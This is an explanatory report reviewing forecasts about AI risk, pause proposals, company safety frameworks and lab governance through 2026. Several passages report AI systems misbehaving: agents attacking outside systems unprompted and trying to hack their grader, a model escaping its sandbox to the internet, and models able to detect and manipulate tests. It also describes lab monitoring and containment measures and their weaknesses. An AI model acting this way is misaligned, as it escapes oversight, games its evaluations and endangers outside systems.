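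The disagreement is about what people infer from an incident. Public attention ends once the damage is repaired if people see an isolated accident, but if they see a trend, each new incident should remind them of earlier ones and leave them more worried than before.

Several incidents in 2026, in which AI models left their test environments or reached outside systems, provided a partial test. They were much milder than the events in Hobbhahn's story, so if the public forgets a thousand deaths within days, it should have forgotten these incidents even faster.

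Concern about AI evading human control lasted longer than a few days. The Associated Press reported in mid-September that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. About three weeks later, on 8 October, Ortutay and Sanders still wrote that this risk, once "the stuff of science fiction", was an increasingly pressing concern.

Polls from the same weeks also found rising concern. This was the main finding of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found worry increasing after a week of public warnings about the technology.

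This favours Schubert, but only modestly. Company leaders issued warnings in the same month, and nobody can tell from these polls whether people were reacting to the incidents, the warnings or fears about work. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in September as in February, although the two polls worded the answers differently. A few weeks is also a short time, and the war figures show how quickly a subject can fade. Hobbhahn's forecast that AI incidents would drop out of the news within days looks wrong for 2026, but it is still unclear whether a deadly incident would change opinion permanently.

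### Is the concern shallow?

Sceptics reply that people can express concern to pollsters without having to act on it. Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) makes a version of this argument, citing a survey by the pollster David Shor in which AI ranked 29th among the issues Americans considered important. It also argues that Americans have disliked social media for ten years and that no meaningful political action has followed.

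People's behaviour seems to support the sceptics. The share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while daily use rose from 14% to 21%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) both found that use was growing even though the public had a poor opinion of AI. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that about half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns.

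Using a chatbot is poor evidence that someone isn't worried about catastrophe, because even a very frightened person has little reason to stop. Quitting would mean losing AI's help while reducing the danger by practically nothing. Familiarity has not reassured people either. Gallup noted that young adults had become more negative about AI despite adopting it.

The 2026 midterm elections provide some evidence for both sides. Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres had a prominent role in major races, so AI had entered electoral politics in a way that social media seldom did. But the issue was largely local and financial. In the Politico poll, 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. Nationally, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare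 and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. Voters who did care about losing control of AI also had no obvious way to show it at the polls, since so many trusted neither party on the subject.

The sceptics are right that few Americans vote on AI risk, but governments may still act on it. Hardly anyone calls plane crashes the country's most important problem, yet American aviation rules are among the strictest in the world. An issue's low priority among voters matters more when an industry fights a rule, because politicians who give way to the industry lose few votes.

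## The calls for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

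During those months, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that labs followed them. The letter also asked lawmakers for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI-generated content and liability for harm. As evidence that a pause was possible, it listed technologies that society had already held back, including human cloning and gain-of-function research on viruses. The second example is weaker, because governments did not ban this research even after COVID.

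The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. Other signers included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, but all three signed the vaguer extinction statement two months later.

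### Predictions from spring 2023

Supporters hoped that the labs would coordinate, or at least that the letter would start a public debate. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* on 29 March that he had not signed it because it understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it", though he preferred a six-month pause to none.

Other critics thought nobody would comply. On the same day, Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, wrote on Twitter that there was "no realistic way to implement a moratorium" unless governments stepped in, which he thought would be awful policy. In early April, Bill Gates told Reuters, "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges." That month Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said a pause would "simply benefit China". A pause by a country's leading developers would likewise give their domestic rivals time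 to catch up.

Researchers whose work the letter cited raised a different objection. The letter's first reference is a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. On 31 March the four replied that the harms of AI were "real and present" and that the letter distracted from them by focusing on imaginary future minds.

The last objection was that a pause could create a hardware overhang. Chipmakers would keep making chips during the pause, so the first training run after it could be much larger than the last one before it. AI would then improve in a jump, and people would miss the chance to learn from the models in between. Belrose's 2023 essay made this argument, and OpenAI had used a version of it a month before the letter to defend building AGI sooner.

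The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Suppose the computing power available for the largest run grows fourfold a year. It would double in six months (4^0.5 = 2) and grow 64-fold in three years. The objection is therefore much stronger against the indefinite moratorium that Yudkowsky wanted than against the letter's six-month pause.

### What happened to the request

The prediction that the labs would not comply was correct for 2023. No leading lab announced a pause that year, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as compliance and complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July.

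The hoped-for public debate also happened. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told *The Guardian* that September that the letter had had more impact than he expected. Hearings and the extinction statement had followed within months, and a summit was planned, although ChatGPT's popularity would have produced some of that attention anyway.

The letter's effect on present harms is harder to check, because nobody knows what lawmakers would have done without it. But they kept working on the subject. In the month when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he signed 18 other AI bills, including the deepfake law, which suggests that talk of catastrophe was not crowding out ordinary AI legislation.

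In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested something close to one of the letter's ideas, that the leading projects might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. They wanted the public to set the limits democratically, as The Decoder reported. Nothing came of the suggestion for three years.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. By late 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter.

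The statement is stricter but easier to sign. It has no end date, which avoids the complaint that six months is too short, and it bans a system that nobody had yet built, so existing products are unaffected. But it does not specify how anyone would recognise a scientific consensus, or at what point a company training a somewhat better model would break the ban.

Protesters made similar demands in the street. PauseAI, a group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful models. Its protests were small, although large majorities tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. About sixty people attended one outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. No major AI power had adopted either the treaty or the prohibition by December 2026.

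### OpenAI stops twice

By then the companies had changed their position. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, Quartz (2026) reported. The offer depended on global peers agreeing and someone enforcing the agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Anthropic had filed to go public days earlier, and its critics had long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising products by calling them dangerous.

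That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. People called it the Hugging Face incident, after a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the response. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on the latest models it meant to release. Engineers used the time to isolate test environments from the internet and extend automated monitoring. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones went ahead. Under the new rules, staff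 must stop an activity if monitoring flags a serious breach and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. It relies partly on models' written reasoning, which Fortune (2026) noted is not always an accurate account of their goals.

In September, Altman began to talk about a wider pause. He told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary one with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The next day, he told Oreskovic that the industry should put egos and competition aside (*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026).

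There was no pact that month, but there was another incident. A research model broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reached the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It later said it did so "at a real competitive cost".

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that in November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model and adopted a waiting period before it uses a new model to help build later ones. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

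| Measure | Who stops | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter (proposed) | All labs | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least 6 months |
| August 2026 pause | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks |
| September 2026 pause | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Pretraining delay, November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks |
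| Waiting period, November 2026 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |

The 2023 letter and OpenAI's pauses both treat training itself as dangerous, whereas most rules apply only once a company releases a model. The letter called for everyone to stop before anything had gone wrong, so that society could write rules. But OpenAI stopped alone to repair its own security after something had gone wrong, and it decided for itself when the repairs were good enough.

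### Proposals for a speed limit

Both companies now say they want to pace development without stopping it. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023 because labs would not have known what to do with the time. He argued that the models of that year were too poor at deceiving people and acting in the world to be worth studying for those dangers, and compared such research to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors (recursive self-improvement) and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do with greater abilities.

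Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to bringing in the evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he suggested putting speed limits into law but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

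Altman and Brockman made their own proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would raise a limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th word of a text of *N* words, then

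loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ  and  perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so labs would promise not to go below a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested such a limit a week earlier. Each lab would wait at the limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone.

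Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out that loss is measured after pretraining, so it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argued that the measure is also easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. He still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures.

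The 2023 forecasting workshop gave even odds to a joint promise by three companies, and the question was still open in early December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were exchanging proposals but had not agreed on a limit.

People who want a full stop were unimpressed. Amodei himself had recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he likened the new offer to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop. He assumed for the sake of argument that a runaway process would take six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay it by twelve weeks.

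### Who was right about the pause

Ng and Gates were right that a letter would not stop the labs. A stronger version of their view, that competition prevents any company from stopping alone, proved false in 2026, but companies have stopped alone only for days or weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that going further requires rivals to do the same, which supports the letter's insistence that a pause include "all key actors."

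Amodei's 2023 objection to a pause is reasonable for alignment research but weaker for the letter's other proposals. Companies did not need dangerous models to agree on safety rules or let auditors in. His evaluators of 2026, three and a half years later, are close to the outside oversight proposed in the letter.

Yudkowsky's claim that a six-month pause was too short is **open**, since nobody tried one. Amodei gave it some indirect support when he wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. But a year or two is far short of an indefinite moratorium, and Amodei was assuming models much more useful for research than those of 2023.

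The warnings about China, laggards and overhang also remain unresolved. OpenAI's "real competitive cost" suggests that rivals gain something when a leader stops, but two pauses of about two weeks are too short to show whether rivals would catch up during a long one. They are even weaker evidence about overhang, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs through the first pause and chip supplies hardly change in two weeks. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI was also so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Chips freed by a pause would probably have gone to serving customers, but they would still have been available for a larger training run afterwards.

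## Company safety frameworks

The 2023 letter asked every lab to stop immediately. Companies have instead promised to stop if certain conditions arise. They make these promises in safety frameworks, their published policies on testing for and limiting catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023.

### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic built the policy on if-then commitments. For biological weapons, the steps are:

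1. The company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Staff evaluate new models for that ability. They have to coax out a model's best performance, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds the safeguards listed for it. These include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.
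4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back and, if necessary, stops training.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

Models keep growing between tests, so Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety margin. The company measured growth in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a model trained with effective compute *C* showed no dangerous ability, that result was meant to hold up to 6*C*. The next test was due by 4*C*, so that the company would never train beyond the range it had checked. This works only if a test on today's model can predict what a much larger one will do. In a review of the policy's first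 year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not make that prediction confidently with its methods.

### What people expected of the promises

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, defended the approach in an October 2023 post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that companies will agree more readily to pause later, under clear conditions, than to pause today, and that governments could then make the same rules binding on everyone.

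Later that month, Siméon Campos of the French nonprofit SaferAI objected in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that Anthropic had not said how much risk it would accept or estimated how much its models posed. A company can easily keep or revise a promise this vague. Pessimists predicted that the frameworks would prove to be safety-washing, and that companies would abandon their promises once keeping them became a competitive disadvantage.

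Anthropic also made an adaptation forecast, like Hubinger's. It knew that it probably could not supply some of the later safeguards alone, such as protection against hackers working for a government. It hoped that by the time models needed these safeguards, the world would see the danger and governments would help. The policy's later history depended on whether this happened.

### From one company to twelve

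In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders test their models, to protect model weights and to help people recognise AI-generated content. By July 2024 nine more companies had joined.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, turned the commitments into a scoring rubric and graded the sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero, but outsiders still couldn't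 rely on its promise because they couldn't check it.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024, were closer to Anthropic's policy. Each company promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a framework defining the risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below its thresholds. Shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an account of its progress, which began with the Preparedness Framework it had adopted in December 2023.

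By early 2026 eleven companies had followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements they share include conditions for halting development and a plan to keep updating the policy. Updates are sensible when the technology changes every few months, but they also let a company rewrite a commitment it would otherwise break.

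Anthropic calls this spread a "race to the top". Amodei has described one way it works. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do so, he wrote, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this happens, but argued that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that the "top" it offers in exchange is "woefully inadequate".

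California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that require frontier developers to have such frameworks. OpenAI now publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. The laws mostly let each company choose its own thresholds.

### Releases that changed

The clearest case of a framework working as intended came in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the policy, at a reasonable cost. At that cost, the company did not have to choose between its promise and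 its position in the market, so the case cannot show which it would have put first.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At "Critical", it must have safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology and added safeguards before launching it. In August 2026, it paused some training, partly because Astra might reach Critical for hacking. This pause came close to the stop in step four. However, the framework allows OpenAI's leadership to reject the advice of its internal safety group.

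Anthropic's longest model delay had little to do with its safety framework. In October 2026 Amodei said that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months because of concerns about hacking (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). None of the capability thresholds in the framework then in force covered hacking, and Anthropic had removed the framework's few references to it weeks before announcing the delay. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but not that a written framework makes it do so.

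### Promises that companies loosened or missed

In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that one round of tests finished three days late and that some tests did not use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

In May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal the model's weights. Anthropic said that few employees could manage such a theft, and that people seeking weapons were more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal it. That may be right, but changing the standard so soon before having to meet it invites suspicion.

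In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its framework and added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

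Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter calling the delay a breach of the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. xAI, Musk's company, had only a draft framework by the Paris deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took six, and released Grok 4 in the meantime.

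### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic removed this commitment when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could help experts make a new kind of biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic promises to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and to tell policymakers about the most worrying threats. The policy recommends that the industry do much more, with each developer making a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not use its models to cause a catastrophe with such a weapon. Making that argument would probably require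 security that can withstand state hackers.

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation people worry about most.

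In place of the old commitment, Anthropic added two forms of disclosure:

- **Risk Reports**, every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because other companies' models are risky anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must approve the report.
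- **The Frontier Safety Roadmap** lists dated goals for security, alignment and other work. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are not "hard commitments".

Anthropic explained the change by reviewing which of its hopes for the policy had come true. The policy had led it to build better safeguards, other companies had copied the idea, and lawmakers had drawn on it. But the thresholds had not produced agreement about risk. Anthropic's models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Passing did not prove that the risk was high either, so Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

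Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. It wrote that federal action on safety was not happening "organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds", which is almost the opposite of what Barnett had forecast. Anthropic had a reason to blame the government, since it was excusing itself from a promise, but Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risk at that time. Anthropic said that without government help, the safeguards it had planned for later levels might be impossible. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that protecting weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

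### Was the old promise ever binding?

Anthropic's safety framework had always allowed exceptions. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of the framework's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that these exceptions made every commitment conditional in principle, although many readers took the promise to pause as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

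Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset, and admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. An escape clause in a footnote is a weak defence if the company let people make those decisions under a false impression.

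Williams and Freund at first viewed Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment negatively, but ended with a fairly favourable view. They worried that without the commitment Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding any disclosure. They also thought a real pause would have been a far more convincing warning than a report in which a company calls a risk unacceptable and proceeds. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it kept the promise and used the escape clause, it would have a reason to understate the danger, so they preferred that it drop the promise openly. They also thought that a company that blames a lack of regulation should campaign harder for regulation.

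The old policy gave Anthropic another reason to understate risk, because admitting that a model had reached a threshold could require very expensive safeguards. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and subjective. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold and kept only a more demanding one.

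Version 3.0 is also relevant to Oliver Habryka's prediction that no one would ever develop tests that a deceptive AI could not fool. Anthropic expects to keep showing that its models will not commit serious sabotage, but says it can't guarantee this because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

### The first test of the new policy

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The changes are listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*:

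| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Defines the AI research threshold more clearly; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the AI research threshold again; limits fully unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

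The research threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development so much that two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, would take one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if other factors are holding progress back and the overall pace is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. The company conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

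The new disclosures did appear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues claim by claim that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes a review of the assessment by Claude. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of its Roadmap goals in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

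In a filing of 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's rate of progress. But outside review is required only for reports on a model that crosses the threshold, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without triggering a review.

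Version 3.0 required Anthropic to do security research, monitor internal work and report on it after reaching the threshold, but imposed no general duty to stop. Amodei announced the pretraining delay twenty days after the filing. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

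This delay resembles what the old policy would have required, except that Anthropic chose it and can end it at will. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news.

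On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the abandoned pause commitment and accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some signers want AI development to go faster, so the statement can't be read as a shared demand for stricter frameworks.

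### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI was meanwhile moving towards safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. A company has to make this argument before it continues, whereas an if-then commitment lets it continue unless its tests find a danger. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

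OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life cycle into research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Training takes place without internet access and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. These rules cover training more fully than most frameworks do, but OpenAI still assesses its own compliance.

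### Which forecasts held

The forecast that frameworks would bind companies has **partly held** for the safeguards now in use. Anthropic built its weapons filters to meet ASL-3 and kept them when it rewrote its policy, although it had narrowed the security standard first. Google and xAI released models before publishing the expected documents. Because Anthropic built and kept those filters, the charge of safety-washing **failed** as a description of its current safeguards, but it fits xAI's conduct in 2025 much better.

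Companies kept their promises about future models less reliably. Anthropic's commitment to pause mattered most for models whose safeguards it could not build or afford. It withdrew the commitment before it had such a model and gave competition as the main reason, so the forecast that companies would drop their promises under competition **held** in its case. The commitment had already led to ASL-3 safeguards, so its withdrawal doesn't show that it was empty from the start. For OpenAI the forecast is **open**. The company stopped some training when a model approached the Critical threshold, but its framework also lets it relax its own requirements if a rival is careless.

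Hubinger's hope that governments would turn the frameworks into law **partly came true**, because lawmakers required companies to have a framework but did not require them to pause. By Anthropic's own account, its forecast that governments would help by the time companies needed them had **failed** by February 2026. Less than four months later, the federal government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its two best models.

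## Corporate structures meant to protect a mission

If a company can rewrite its own safety framework, its caution depends on the people who control it. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who choose and dismiss the chief executive. The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic worried that this arrangement would favour profit when it conflicted with safety, and each group tried to change it.

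### Three attempts to limit investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that its founders wanted to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". But training large models cost far more than donors could cover, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and chose its own new members. Investors had no vote, and their returns were capped. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Altman presented the board's power over him as a safeguard. "The board can fire me," he told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023. "I think that's important."

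DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 on condition that Google set up an ethics board, whose members Google never named. They then spent years negotiating for a legal structure closer to a nonprofit's, arguing that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. They had little leverage because they had already sold the company. Google ended the talks in 2021 and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023.

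Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that this protects directors from investors' lawsuits if they put safety first. But nothing in this corporate form requires them to, and only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives this as the reason for adding a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock and would gain the right to elect a majority of the board within four years.

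Anthropic expected the trust to stay out of everyday business and to matter in "extreme events". For example, it could make sure leaders had reasons to test models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. The company called the trust an experiment and did not yet recommend it to others.

Sceptics of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust focused on a clause that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had disclosed the clause but not the size of the supermajority required. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The post also warned against assuming that power in an AI company matches what is on paper, and gave OpenAI as an example.

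### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

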